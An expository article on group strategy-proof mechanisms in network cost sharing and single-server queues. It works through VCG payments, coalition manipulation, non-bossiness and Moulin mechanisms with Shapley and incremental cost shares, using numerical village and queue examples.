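# Group strategy-proof mechanisms for network cost sharing and queues

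## Sharing the cost of a network and ordering a queue

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies collective decisions in which each participant, or agent, has a stake in the outcome and privately knows some of the relevant facts. A mechanism is a rule that turns a report from each agent into an outcome and a set of payments. It is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Roughly, it is group strategy-proof if no coalition of agents can gain by misreporting together.

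Economists and computer scientists have studied group strategy-proofness closely in two settings, network cost sharing and queues. In the first, a group of households, firms or internet users must settle who gets a connection and what each of them pays. In the second, several people need a facility that can serve only one of them at a time. In both, the designer wants honest reports, the best outcome for the group as a whole, and payments that balance. Even when nobody colludes, it is generally impossible to achieve all three in network cost sharing, though it is possible in the simplest queues.

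### Connecting homes to a shared line

Schoppmann (2009), in *Collusion-Resistant Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, gives the example of a remote village whose residents want high-speed internet. Some badly need to work from home, while others do not own a computer. The local government has to decide which homes to connect and at what price, without knowing what a connection is worth to each resident.

In the model, each home i has a private value vᵢ, the most it would pay for a connection, and submits a bid bᵢ, which may differ from vᵢ. The designer knows the cost C(S) of connecting any set S of homes. The mechanism chooses which set to connect and a payment xᵢ for each home. A connected home gains vᵢ − xᵢ, and an unconnected home that pays nothing gains zero. Economists call these preferences quasi-linear because money counts one for one, so it makes sense to add up gains and losses across agents.

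Suppose the line to the village costs 6 and each home costs 1 more to hook up. Connecting a set S of homes then costs C(S) = 6 + |S|, where |S| is the number of homes in S, or zero if nobody connects. One home costs 7, two cost 8 and three cost 9. Costs of this kind are submodular, which means adding an agent to a larger served set costs no more than adding it to a smaller one contained in it. Suppose there are three homes, with values 6, 5 and 2.

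Mechanisms in this literature must meet three requirements, which Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, treat as the minimum for a reasonable mechanism. Voluntary participation means that an unconnected home pays nothing and a connected home pays at most its bid, so an honest bidder never loses by taking part. No subsidy, which later authors call "no positive transfers", means that the mechanism never pays a home to join. Consumer sovereignty means that every home has some bid high enough to guarantee it a connection, whatever the others bid. Without this last requirement, a mechanism that never connected anyone would be strategyproof and budget-balanced.

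Schoppmann also allows negative bids, so that a home can be sure of staying out. This matters when coalitions form, because a member may want to step aside to help the others.

### Ordering a queue

In the queueing problem, everyone is served eventually, and only the order of service can vary. Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami (2019), in *Recent developments in the queueing problem*, mention a university department whose members all want to move into a new building as soon as possible. There is one server, and every job takes one period. Agent i has a private waiting cost θᵢ per period. If agent i is in position k, they wait k − 1 periods, at a total cost of (k − 1)θᵢ. The mechanism sets the order and a transfer tᵢ for each agent i, which is positive if they receive money and negative if they pay. Agent i's utility is tᵢ − (k − 1)θᵢ.

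If three agents with waiting costs 9, 5 and 2 are served in that order, the first loses nothing, the second loses 5 and the third loses 2 × 2 = 4, for a total of 9. The reverse order gives a total of 5 + 18 = 23. Serving agents from the highest waiting cost to the lowest always gives the smallest total. If an agent with a lower cost is directly ahead of one with a higher cost, swapping them adds the lower cost to the total and removes the higher one.

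Some queues use no money, as in *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026), so the designer cannot use the transfers tᵢ.

### Truthfulness, budget balance and efficiency

A simple cost-sharing rule can fail to be strategy-proof. Suppose the village builds the line whenever the bids cover the cost, and splits the bill in proportion to the bids. If every home bids its true value, home 1 pays 6/13 of 9, or about 4.15. If home 1 bids 4 instead, the bids sum to 11, which still covers the cost, so the village builds the line and home 1 pays only 4/11 of 9, or about 3.27.

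The scheme fails because a home's bid affects its own price. Schoppmann gives the standard test for the network model. A mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when each home's price depends only on the other homes' bids, and the home is connected at that price if it bids more and goes without if it bids less. A home that bids exactly its price is indifferent, and the test doesn't specify whether it is connected. This hardly matters for a single agent, but Schoppmann regards it as the main difficulty for coalitions, since an indifferent home can change its bid to help its neighbours without losing anything.

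Budget balance requires the payments in the network to sum to C(S). The queue has no service cost to recover, so its transfers must sum to zero.

Efficiency means that the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total welfare. In the queue this is the order with the lowest total waiting cost. In the network, welfare is the sum of the connected homes' values minus C(S). One can also measure a network outcome by its social cost, which is C(S) plus the values of the homes left out. For the village the two measures come out as follows:

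| Homes connected | Service cost | Welfare | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 only | 7 | −1 | 14 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

In every row, welfare and social cost sum to 13, the total of the three values, so the set with the highest welfare also has the lowest social cost. The choice between the two measures matters only when expressing a mechanism's shortfall from the optimum as a ratio. *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2018) uses social cost for this ratio because, even for very simple cost functions, strategy-proof mechanisms that recover a fixed fraction of the cost cannot guarantee any fraction of the maximum welfare.

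### VCG mechanisms and the Green–Laffont result

One family of mechanisms delivers truthfulness and efficiency together in almost any quasi-linear setting. It carries the initials of William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published the underlying ideas between 1961 and 1973. A VCG mechanism picks the outcome with the highest reported welfare and then charges agent i

*payment of i = hᵢ(the others' reports) − (the others' reported value for the outcome − the cost of providing it)*

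where hᵢ can be any function that does not depend on i's own report. In the queue, where providing the service costs nothing, the others' "value" is simply minus their total waiting cost.

Agent i's net benefit is its true value for the outcome minus this payment. This equals i's true value plus the others' reported values, minus the cost, minus hᵢ. Agent i cannot influence hᵢ. The other terms add up to total welfare, calculated from i's true value and the others' reports, and the mechanism maximises this sum when i reports truthfully. Lying therefore cannot make i better off.

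In the village, the three requirements leave the designer only one choice of hᵢ. A home that bids zero would add 1 or more to the cost and nothing to the value, so an efficient mechanism leaves it out, and it must then pay nothing. That forces hᵢ to equal the highest welfare the other homes could reach without i. Each home therefore pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

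Homes 2 and 3 together value the line at 7. Connecting them without home 1 would cost 8, so they would go without the line and their welfare would be 0. With home 1 included, the efficient choice is to connect all three at a cost of 9. This is 2 more than the combined value of homes 2 and 3, so home 1 pays 2. The same calculation gives payments of 1 each for homes 2 and 3. The payments total 4, which is 5 less than the cost.

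Even if all three homes valued a connection at 10, each would pay only 1, and nobody would pay for the line itself. In a more extreme example from Schoppmann, two agents each value a service at 1, the service costs 1 however many use it, and the mechanism serves both and collects nothing. Moulin and Shenker prove that with submodular costs, only one strategy-proof and efficient mechanism satisfies voluntary participation and no subsidy. They also prove that this mechanism never runs a surplus, so a village that insists on efficiency needs an outside source of money.

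Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, under broad assumptions, only VCG mechanisms are both strategy-proof and efficient, and that in general no choice of the functions hᵢ balances the budget at every profile of reports. Holmstrom (1979) extended the first result to any convex domain of preferences, one that contains every mixture of any two of its members. The possible waiting costs in a queue form such a domain, so any efficient and strategy-proof mechanism for a queue must be a VCG mechanism.

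Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, show how much welfare is lost by requiring a balanced budget when agents may have any preferences over the alternatives, within bounds. In their example, a group of friends chooses a film, and those who get their way pay those who do not. Any deterministic mechanism that is strategy-proof, balances the budget and treats the alternatives symmetrically must have at least one "sink", an agent whose preferences it ignores when choosing the film and who collects the money the others pay. With the best such mechanism, the worst-case welfare loss per agent shrinks in proportion to one over the number of agents.

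The choice between efficiency and budget balance depends on who runs the mechanism. Moulin and Shenker contrast a public authority, which has a mandate to maximise welfare and can absorb a deficit, with a group of users who must cover the cost with their own money. They also describe cases in between, such as a neighbourhood that wants a network of bicycle trails and might be able to draw on the wider community's budget. They prefer to give up efficiency, largely because the budget-balanced mechanisms they study also resist manipulation by coalitions, while the efficient one is extremely vulnerable to it.

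### Why the single-server queue is an exception

The Green–Laffont conflict between strategy-proofness, efficiency and budget balance depends on what preferences agents can have. It can be avoided in a queue with linear waiting costs, where each further period of waiting costs an agent the same amount. Mitra (2001), in *Mechanism design in queueing problems*, credits a 1998 paper he wrote with Sen with proving that such a queue admits mechanisms with all three properties. Chun and colleagues also credit Suijs (1996).

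The reason is that the total waiting cost is a sum of terms that each involve only two agents. In an efficient queue, the agent with the lower waiting cost in each pair waits one period while the server handles the other, so the pair adds the smaller of its two waiting costs to the total. With costs of 9, 5 and 2, the pairs contribute 5, 2 and 2, which gives the 9 found above. For three agents, the VCG transfers balance if the functions hᵢ, counted as money paid out to the agents, sum to twice this total. Each hᵢ must leave out agent i's own report, which is possible because each pair's term, doubled, can go into the third agent's function. In the example, agent 1 pays 5, agent 2 pays nothing and agent 3 receives 5. The same approach works for larger queues, since every pair still leaves out at least one agent.

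Two agents are too few because, with no third agent, a function of agent 1's cost and a function of agent 2's cost would have to sum to the smaller of the two costs. Suppose agent 1's cost is 1 or 3 and agent 2's is 2 or 4. The profiles (1, 2) and (3, 4) together use the same four function values as (1, 4) and (3, 2), so the smaller costs would need to have the same total in both cases. But they sum to 1 + 3 = 4 for the first two profiles and 1 + 2 = 3 for the other two. *Group Strategyproofness in Queueing Models* (Mitra and Mutuswami, 2006) establishes the two-agent impossibility by a similar argument.

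With three or more agents, a mechanism can keep individuals from gaining by lying in this queue without losing efficiency or money. Mitra and Mutuswami point out that groups can still manipulate the mechanisms that do this. Coalitions are therefore the interesting test for queues, whereas in the network the designer has to sacrifice something even before considering coalitions.

### No payments between coalition members

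In both literatures, group strategy-proofness assumes that members of a coalition can coordinate their reports but cannot make side payments, meaning payments to one another outside the mechanism. The mechanism itself may still charge some agents and compensate others, as it does when it transfers 5 from the first agent in the queue to the last.

The village example shows why the assumption matters. Under the VCG payments above, suppose home 2 raises its bid from 5 to 6. Home 1's payment falls from 2 to 1, and home 2 still pays 1. If home 1 could give home 2 half of its saving, both would gain. If it cannot, home 1 gains and home 2 is unaffected, and stronger and weaker versions of group strategy-proofness differ on whether this counts as a manipulation.

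According to Schoppmann, James Schummer's results on bribery imply that only trivial mechanisms, in which no agent's utility depends on what the others do, can rule out paid favours as well. In the village, each home would then face a fixed price regardless of who else joined, but no fixed prices add up to 7 for any one home, 8 for any two and 9 for all three.

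## When a group can gain by misreporting together

Banning side payments does not protect a VCG mechanism from collusion. Suppose two homes each value a connection at 5, and the cost is still C(S) = 6 + |S|. Connecting both costs 8 and gives a welfare of 2, while connecting only one would cost 7, more than its value of 5. The mechanism connects both and charges each the loss it causes the other. Without home 1, home 2 would not be connected and welfare would be 0. With home 1, home 2's value minus the full cost is 5 − 8 = −3. Home 1 therefore pays 3, and so does home 2, so each gains 2.

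Now suppose both homes bid 10. The mechanism still connects both, but home 2's bid would be enough to justify the line on its own, for a welfare of 10 − 7 = 3. Home 1 pays 3 − (10 − 8) = 1, and so does home 2. Each home's net gain rises from 2 to 4, and the shortfall against the cost grows from 2 to 6.

A home's bid can change its neighbour's price but not its own. Between 1 and 7, each extra unit a home bids lowers the other's price by one unit. The two homes can therefore help each other by both bidding higher, but this is risky. If one bids 10 and the other backs out and bids zero, the first gets the line to itself for 7 and loses 2.

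Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, give a similar example for a yes-or-no decision on a public project. Three people value the project at −3, 1 and 1, so honest reports add up to −1 and the mechanism rejects the project. If the two supporters each report 3, the project goes ahead. Neither owes any tax, because neither report changes the decision on its own. If the opponent had reported −5, each supporter would have owed a tax of 2 for a project worth 1 to them.

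Because of this risk, Green and Laffont expect collusion to matter less in large populations. They assume that coalition members' beliefs about everyone else's total follow a normal distribution, and they consider coalitions smaller than roughly the square root of the population. As the population grows, the chance that any of these coalitions could raise each member's expected gain by a given amount falls towards zero. Since the result depends on a large population, it gives little reason to expect less collusion in a village of two or three homes.

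### Strong, weak and pairwise versions

Definitions of group strategy-proofness differ in how many agents may collude and in what counts as success. In all of them, a coalition's members change their reports while everyone else's stay fixed, and judge the result by their true values.

A mechanism is strongly group strategy-proof if no coalition can misreport to make one member better off without making another worse off. It is weakly group strategy-proof if no coalition can misreport to make all its members strictly better off. Pairwise strategy-proofness requires the weak condition only for coalitions of one or two agents.

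The network literature uses "group-strategyproof", without a qualifier, for the strong version. "Pairwise" has two meanings. *Weak group strategy-proof and queue-efficient mechanisms for the queueing problem* (Mukherjee, 2012) follows other queueing papers in counting a manipulation only if both partners gain. *Pairwise strategy-proofness and self-enforcing manipulation* (Serizawa, 2006) applies the strong test to pairs, and the table lists the resulting property as "strongly pairwise".

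| Coalitions covered | Nobody can gain unless another member loses | Members cannot all gain |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | strongly group strategy-proof | weakly group strategy-proof |
| One or two agents | strongly pairwise strategy-proof | pairwise strategy-proof |

Each property in the table implies the one to its right and the one below it, and all four imply ordinary strategy-proofness. The VCG mechanism for the two homes has none of these properties, because a pair can misreport together and both gain.

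The balanced mechanism for three agents in a queue meets the weak condition but not the strong one. With waiting costs of 9, 5 and 2, the first agent pays the third agent 5, which is the second agent's reported cost. If the second agent reports 6 instead, the order stays the same and the third agent receives 6. The third agent gains 1 and the second loses nothing, so the mechanism fails the strong condition. Mitra and Mutuswami prove that no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members, so the weak condition holds.

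### Agents who are indifferent

In the network, whether a mechanism has the strong property can depend on how it treats an agent who bids exactly the price offered. Suppose a mechanism offers agent 1 a connection for 7, then offers agent 2 a connection for 1 if agent 1 accepts and for 7 if not. Agent 2 values a connection at 4. Agent 1 values a connection at 7, so its net gain is zero whether or not it connects.

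If the mechanism leaves out agents who bid exactly their price, agent 1 gets no connection and agent 2 turns down the offer of 7. If agent 1 bid 8 instead, it would pay 7 for a connection worth 7 to it, and agent 2 would get a connection for 1 and gain 3. The mechanism therefore fails the strong test, but it passes the weak one because agent 1 always faces a price of 7 and so can never gain from a joint misreport.

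If the mechanism instead serves agents who bid exactly their price, it is strongly group strategy-proof. Agent 1 then accepts the price of 7 without needing to lie. If it valued the connection at less than 7, it could help agent 2 only by paying more than the connection was worth to it.

With other prices, serving indifferent agents is the wrong choice. In an example from Schoppmann, agent 2 always pays 1, while agent 1 pays 2 if agent 2 is also served and 1 if not. Suppose agent 1 values the service at 2 and agent 2 values it at 1. If the mechanism serves both, agent 2 can drop out by bidding less than 1, which lowers agent 1's price to 1 and leaves agent 2 no worse off. This mechanism passes the strong test only if it does not serve agent 2 when agent 2 is indifferent.

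An indifferent agent's presence can lower one neighbour's price and raise another's. Whether or not the mechanism serves the agent, one of the neighbours would then gain if the agent misreported to reverse that decision, and the agent would lose nothing by doing so. Formal conditions on ties are therefore central to the complete characterisation of strongly group strategy-proof cost sharing.

### Between the strong and the weak version

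Schoppmann doubts that people would behave as agent 2 does in his example. He suggests that someone willing to pay up to 1 for a service would rather get it at that price than go without, much as a collector would rather win an auction at their limit than lose it. He calls such agents "service-aware" and uses the idea to define two more properties.

Group strategy-proofness against service-aware players applies the strong test to agents who prefer getting the service when their net gain is the same either way. Agent 2 would then refuse to drop out, so the mechanism that serves both agents passes. This property neither implies ordinary strong group strategy-proofness nor follows from it. For example, a mechanism that offers everyone a fixed price and turns away those who bid exactly that price is strongly group strategy-proof in the ordinary sense, but a service-aware agent who values the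 service at that price would overbid to get it.

The weak version of this property does not change preferences and assumes only that nobody joins a coalition if they would lose the service by doing so. Both the ordinary strong property and the service-aware one imply this weak version. It in turn implies weak group strategy-proofness, because if every member of a coalition strictly gains, every member must end up with the service, so nobody has lost it.

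Schoppmann also considers Juarez's proposal to exclude values that exactly equal one of the mechanism's possible prices. One could treat these cases as negligible because there are only finitely many such prices. If those values are excluded, any mechanism with the weak service-aware property is strongly group strategy-proof.

Some favours don't depend on ties. In another of Schoppmann's examples, agent 1's price is 3 if agent 2 bids at least 1, and 2 otherwise. Agent 2's price is 1 if agent 1 bids at least 3, and 2 otherwise. If their values are 2.5 and 1.5, neither can afford the service. But if agent 2 bids 0.5, agent 1 gets the service for 2 and gains 0.5, while agent 2 still goes without. Neither value equals a possible price, and nobody gives up the service, so the mechanism fails even the weak service-aware test. It is still weakly group strategy-proof, because agent 1's price falls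 only if agent 2 bids too little to get the service, so the two can never both gain. In the queue, the second agent also helps the third without being at a tie.

### When resisting pairs is enough

Schoppmann proves that, in the network, a separable mechanism that passes the strong test for pairs also passes it for coalitions of any size. A mechanism is separable if payments depend only on who gets the service and not otherwise on the bids. Hervé Moulin had already shown that every strongly group strategy-proof mechanism is separable, so passing the strong test for coalitions of every size is equivalent to being separable and passing it for pairs.

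His proof assumes the opposite and takes the smallest coalition that can manipulate the mechanism. Somebody outside it must lose. Otherwise, all the agents together could produce the same outcome with extreme bids, very high for those who get the service and negative for the rest. Resistance to manipulation by pairs already rules out such a manipulation.

The coalition's members then change their bids one at a time, starting with those who newly get the service at a price equal to their value. Once these members have switched, the remaining switches cannot hurt anyone, because otherwise a smaller coalition could manipulate. If at most one member switched in this first stage, the outsider does not lose, which is a contradiction. If two or more did, the remaining switches cannot help anyone either, but Schoppmann shows that one of the members who switched first would gain from them.

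A mechanism for three agents shows why separability matters. If all three bid exactly 1, it serves everyone at a price of 1. Otherwise, it serves only the agents who bid more than their price. Each price is then 1, except that agent 3's is 2 when agents 1 and 2 both bid more than 1. Suppose the agents value the service at 2, 2 and 3. If they bid honestly, all three are served at prices of 1, 1 and 2. If they all bid 1 instead, agent 3 saves 1 and the others lose nothing. No pair can do this. If only agent 1 or agent 2 lowers its bid to 1, agent 3's price falls, but the agent who lowered its bid loses a service worth more to it than the price. The mechanism is not separable, because agent 3 can pay either 2 or 1 when the same three agents are served. Schoppmann extends the idea to any number of agents, with mechanisms that only the full group can manipulate.

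A mechanism that resists pairs in the strong sense is also weakly group strategy-proof, even without separability, but resisting them in the weak sense is not enough, even with separability. Schoppmann gives a counterexample with six agents. The first three each value the service at 2, and each has a partner who values it at exactly 1 and pays 1. Each of the three pays 2 if their partner gets the service and 1 if not. Agent 2's bid determines whether agent 1's partner gets the service, and therefore what agent 1 pays. In the same way, agent 3's bid determines agent 2's price, and agent 1's bid determines agent 3's. If all three bid 1, their partners lose the service and each of the three gains 1. In any pair drawn from the three, only one agent can lower the other's price, so the two never both gain.

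Serizawa weakens the strong pairwise condition by ignoring manipulations in which one partner could do even better by breaking the agreement. The VCG mechanism fails even this weaker condition, because when both homes agree to bid 10, neither can do better by changing its own bid.

In economies with one private good and one public good, Serizawa's condition forces each person's contribution to depend only on how much of the public good the group produces, much as separability ties payments to who gets the service. For standard preferences in these economies, the condition is equivalent to strong group strategy-proofness. Shinozaki (2022), in *Characterizing pairwise strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with money*, finds something similar when a single object is for sale. Serizawa's condition, strong pairwise strategy-proofness and group strategy-proofness each lead to the same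 class of rules when combined with a mild condition called non-imposition.

### Non-bossiness

An agent is "bossy" if it can change another agent's service or payment by changing its report, while its own service and payment stay the same. A mechanism is non-bossy if no agent can do this. Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein introduced non-bossiness in 1981. The VCG mechanism is bossy because a home can lower its neighbour's price without changing its own connection or payment.

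Mutuswami (2005), in *Strategyproofness, non-bossiness and group strategyproofness in a cost sharing model*, proved that a strategy-proof and non-bossy cost-sharing mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof. Suppose a coalition lies and all its members strictly gain. Each member must be getting the service for less than its true value. If one member reports its true value instead, its outcome stays the same, because its price does not depend on its own bid and its value is above that price. By non-bossiness, everyone else's outcome stays the same too. The other members can switch to their true values one by one in the same way. Once they have all done so, the outcome is still the one they obtained by lying, so the lie gained them nothing.

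The argument fails for the strong version, where a member may get the service at a price equal to its value. If that member reports truthfully instead, its report equals the price, and the mechanism might not serve it. Mutuswami therefore adds a condition called weak utility non-bossiness, which says that an agent whose misreport leaves its own utility unchanged cannot make anyone else better off. A mechanism that meets all three conditions is strongly group strategy-proof.

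Schoppmann's result on pairs is more general than Mutuswami's. Mutuswami's three conditions imply both separability and strong resistance to pairs, but some strongly group strategy-proof mechanisms are bossy. For example, suppose two agents each face a fixed price of 1, and when agent 2 bids exactly 1, she gets the service only if agent 1 also bids exactly 1. If agent 1 bids 2 instead, agent 2 loses the service and agent 1's outcome stays the same. Agent 2 was indifferent between getting the service at that price and not getting it, so neither agent gains or loses.

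### When individual strategy-proofness is enough

In some settings, a rule that no individual can manipulate is also one that no group can manipulate. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, give conditions on the set of possible preferences under which this holds for every rule, and partly answer whether those conditions are necessary. The examples in the working-paper version, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2009), include single-peaked preferences, where each person has an ideal point on a line and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction.

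Suppose three neighbours want 2, 5 and 9 street lamps, and the rule picks the median of their reports, 5. The neighbour who wants 9 is already above the median and cannot raise it by asking for 10. It would rise only if one of the other two asked for more than 5, and that neighbour would then be worse off. Likewise, the neighbour who wants 2 can get a lower median only if one of the others asks for fewer than 5, which would leave that other neighbour worse off.

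These conditions cannot cover all the preferences possible in the village, since the VCG mechanism there is strategy-proof but two homes can still manipulate it together. Particular cost-sharing rules may still have both properties. *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies*, by Barberà, Berga and Moreno, traces the equivalence to a structure shared by well-known rules for cost sharing, matching, house allocation and auctions. A follow-up, *Group-Strategy-Proofness In Private-Good Economies*, subtitled "Revisited", reaches the same conclusion from different conditions, based on a new interpretation of bossiness. The new conditions cover all the rules in the earlier paper and a family of priority rules that the earlier conditions do not cover.

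### Which version to require

Mitra and Mutuswami call the strong version demanding because it rules out lies that benefit only some members of a coalition. According to Mukherjee, they also argue that it presumes agents can arrange credible side payments. Under a VCG mechanism, an agent can never do better than report honestly, so an agent who lies to benefit someone else needs another reason, and payment is an obvious one. Mukherjee thinks this assumption is not always reasonable and uses the weak version.

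The case for the strong version is that an agent who loses nothing by misreporting may do so without being paid. The second agent in the queue, for example, loses nothing by reporting 6 instead of 5, and might do it for a colleague who asked. The strong version is also much easier to satisfy than resistance to side payments. The mechanism that offers agent 1 a connection for 7 and serves indifferent agents satisfies it, even though agent 2 could profitably pay agent 1 to accept if agent 1 valued the connection at 6.

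But a favour like this is safe for the helper only if they know what the others will report. If the first agent's waiting cost were 5.5 instead of 9, the second agent's report of 6 would move them to the front of the queue, and they would pay 5.5 to avoid a wait that costs them 5. Colluders who all expect to gain also take risks, as the two homes do when they bid 10, but they can weigh those risks against the expected gain.

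Schoppmann accepts that the strong version relies on demanding assumptions, namely that agents know each other's values, can make binding agreements and will misreport without benefiting themselves. He considers it appropriate when side payments are unlikely but agents can communicate freely and would help each other for nothing. He also sees his result on pairs as a partial defence. A separable mechanism that prevents two agents from gaining by colluding also satisfies the strong version, so the objection that large coalitions are hard to organise is much weaker.

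In network cost sharing, strongly group strategy-proof mechanisms can recover the full cost whenever costs are submodular, but with some loss of efficiency. For queues, Mitra and Mutuswami show that an efficient mechanism can be weakly group strategy-proof but not strongly so.

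## Prices that fall as more people join

If the homes in the village that connect split the bill equally, each pays 3 when all three connect, 4 when two do, and 7 when only one does. Each new home adds 1 to the total cost but also pays part of the 6 for the shared line, so the homes already connected never pay more when another joins.

A cost-sharing scheme lists a price ξ(i, S) for every set S of homes that might connect and every home i in S. It is cross-monotonic if no home's price rises when the set grows:

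*ξ(i, T) ≤ ξ(i, S) whenever i is in S and S is contained in T*

Moulin (1999), in *Incremental cost sharing*, proved that any scheme with this property leads to a strongly group strategy-proof mechanism.

### The Moulin mechanism

The mechanism begins with every home and removes those that cannot afford their price:

1. Collect a bid from each home, and let S be the set of all homes.
2. Look up the price ξ(i, S) of each home in S.
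3. If every home in S bid at least its price, connect all of S at these prices and stop.
4. Otherwise, remove the homes that bid less than their price and go back to step 2.

Suppose homes 1, 2 and 3 value a connection at 5, 4.5 and 2.5, bid honestly and split costs equally. The first price is 3 each, so home 3 drops out. The price for the other two rises to 4, which both are willing to pay, so they connect and together pay the full cost of 8.

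With values of 5, 3.5 and 2.5, home 3 again drops out at a price of 3. The price then rises to 4, which is too high for home 2, and home 1 will not pay 7 for the line on its own. Nobody connects, although the three connections are worth 11 in total and would cost 9. If home 1 paid 3.5, home 2 paid 3 and home 3 paid 2.5, all three could connect without any home paying more than its connection is worth to it. But a mechanism that cut home 3's price because of its low bid would give it a reason to bid low.

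The mechanism meets the three basic requirements. No price is negative, no home pays more than its bid, and a bid of 7 guarantees a connection because no price exceeds 7. The mechanism also balances the budget whenever the prices for each set of homes add up to the cost of serving it. If the prices cover only a fixed fraction of the cost, the mechanism recovers at least that fraction.

The order of removal does not change the result. Schäfer (2010), in *Cost Sharing and Approximation Algorithms*, simultaneously removes everyone who cannot afford the current price, while Roughgarden and Sundararajan remove one agent at a time. Suppose the homes in some set could all afford their prices if only they connected. None of them can be the first of the set to drop out, because until then the whole set is still present, and additional homes never raise its members' prices. Both versions therefore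 end with the largest set whose members can all afford to connect.

### Why coalitions cannot manipulate it

The proof of strong group strategy-proofness uses the same idea. Suppose a coalition misreports and the mechanism connects a set S′ as a result.

In the first case, honest bidding would have removed at least one home in S′, and home i is the first of these to go. It is removed because its price exceeds what its connection is worth to it. All of S′ is still present at that point, so by cross-monotonicity the price home i pays after the misreport is at least as high. Home i therefore loses from the misreport, since honest bidding would have left it with a gain of zero. The mechanism never charges a home more than its bid, so home i must have overbid, which makes it a member of the coalition.

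In the remaining case, every home in S′ would also have connected under honest bidding. The misreport therefore added no homes to the connected set, so the homes in S′ pay at least as much as they would have under honest bidding. Any home that dropped out gave up a connection priced at no more than its value to that home. So no home gains, whether or not it is in the coalition.

The proof works only if the mechanism connects homes that bid exactly their price. Suppose home 3 valued a connection at exactly 3 and the mechanism turned it away. It could bid slightly more, connect for 3 and lower the others' price from 4 to 3 without being worse off itself.

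Homes could still manipulate the mechanism through side payments. If their values are 5, 4.5 and 2.5, home 3 would lose 0.5 by bidding 3, but its neighbours would each save 1 and could pay it to make that bid.

Moulin and Shenker describe the mechanism as the outcome of a game in which each home says yes or no and those who say yes share the cost. With the same values, it is an equilibrium for homes 1 and 2 to say yes. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to say no, since nobody would pay 7 to be the only one connected, but homes 1 and 2 would both gain if they switched to yes together. The mechanism selects the first equilibrium, which no coalition would want to leave.

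### Shapley shares and incremental shares

Equal division makes sense in the village because the homes all cost the same to connect. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, extends the idea to homes with different costs. Imagine that the homes in S arrive in a random order, with every order equally likely, and that each pays the amount it adds to the cost. A home's Shapley share is its average payment:

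*share of i = Σ [|T|! (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|!] × [C(T ∪ {i}) − C(T)]*

The sum runs over all sets T of other homes in S that might arrive before i, and the first bracket is the probability that exactly the homes in T arrive before i. In the village, the first arrival pays 7 and the other two pay 1 each. Each home is equally likely to be first, second or third, so its share is (7 + 1 + 1)/3 = 3.

Shapley shares are cross-monotonic when costs are submodular. If another home joins and arrives after home i in the random order, the amount that i adds to the cost doesn't change. If it arrives before i, that amount cannot increase. Home i's average payment therefore cannot rise.

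An incremental scheme adds users in one fixed order and charges each the cost they add, instead of averaging over all orders. If the order is 1, 2, 3, the first connected home pays 7 and each later one pays 1. This scheme is also cross-monotonic when costs are submodular, although it treats identical homes very differently. Moulin and Shenker suggest it for cases where some users have a stronger claim than others, for example because of seniority. Users with the strongest claims go last, when they add the least to the cost.

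Under any budget-balanced and cross-monotonic scheme, a home pays no more in a group than it would alone, and no less than it adds to the group's cost. The lower limit holds because the other homes would exactly cover their own cost without it, and they cannot pay more once it joins. By the same reasoning, no group of homes pays more than it would cost to serve that group separately, so none has a reason to leave and build its own line.

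Some well-known ways of dividing costs are not cross-monotonic. Moulin and Shenker mention the nucleolus, a standard solution in cooperative game theory, as an example.

### What submodular costs allow

Cross-monotonic prices are essentially the only way to achieve both strong group strategy-proofness and full cost recovery when costs are submodular. Moulin proved this, and Moulin and Shenker restate his theorem. Any budget-balanced and strongly group strategy-proof mechanism that meets the three basic requirements gives every agent the same net gain as some Moulin mechanism, whatever the agents' values. The two mechanisms can differ only in how they treat indifferent agents.

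An example with two homes shows why other prices fail. Suppose a home that connects alone pays 7, but when both connect, home 1 pays 7.5 and home 2 pays 0.5. These prices cover the cost exactly, but home 1's price rises when home 2 joins. Suppose also that home 1 values a connection at 7.25 and home 2 values one at 2.

Home 2 cannot afford the line alone, and home 1 cannot afford to share it, so the mechanism must connect either home 1 alone or nobody. If home 1 bid high enough to guarantee a connection, home 2 could connect for 0.5, so a strategy-proof mechanism would have to connect both homes, and home 1 would pay 7.5. Home 1's price must therefore be 7.5 as long as home 2 bids 2. Home 1 values a connection at only 7.25, so nobody connects. But if home 2 bids zero, home 1 gets the line for 7 and gains 0.25, while home 2 loses nothing.

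This manipulation is possible because home 2 pays less when it shares the line than when it connects alone. With submodular costs, connecting two homes together never costs more than connecting them separately, so if sharing raises one home's price above its stand-alone cost, the other home must pay less than its own stand-alone cost. Costs that rise more steeply need not have this effect, which makes other mechanisms possible.

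Moulin's theorem also requires each agent to want at most one unit of service. If agents could order several units, and submodularity and decreasing marginal costs held, the incremental schemes would be almost the only ones left.

### The smallest worst-case loss

In *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* (2001), the published version of their 1996 paper, Moulin and Shenker use efficiency to choose among the cross-monotonic schemes. They show that the Shapley shares have a smaller worst-case welfare loss than any other such scheme.

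These mechanisms can be inefficient only by leaving out too many agents, since everyone they connect belongs to the largest efficient set. The loss is greatest when each home's value is just below the price at which it drops out. With equal shares in the village, those values are just under 3, 4 and 7. Nobody connects, although connecting all three homes would be worth almost 14 and cost 9, so the loss is almost 5.

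The incremental scheme with the order 1, 2, 3 can do much worse. If all three values are just under 7, home 1 refuses to pay 7, home 2 then faces the same price and refuses, and so does home 3. The loss is almost 12. If the homes instead dropped out in the opposite order, at prices of 1, 1 and 7, their values would add up to less than the cost of 9, so there would be no loss.

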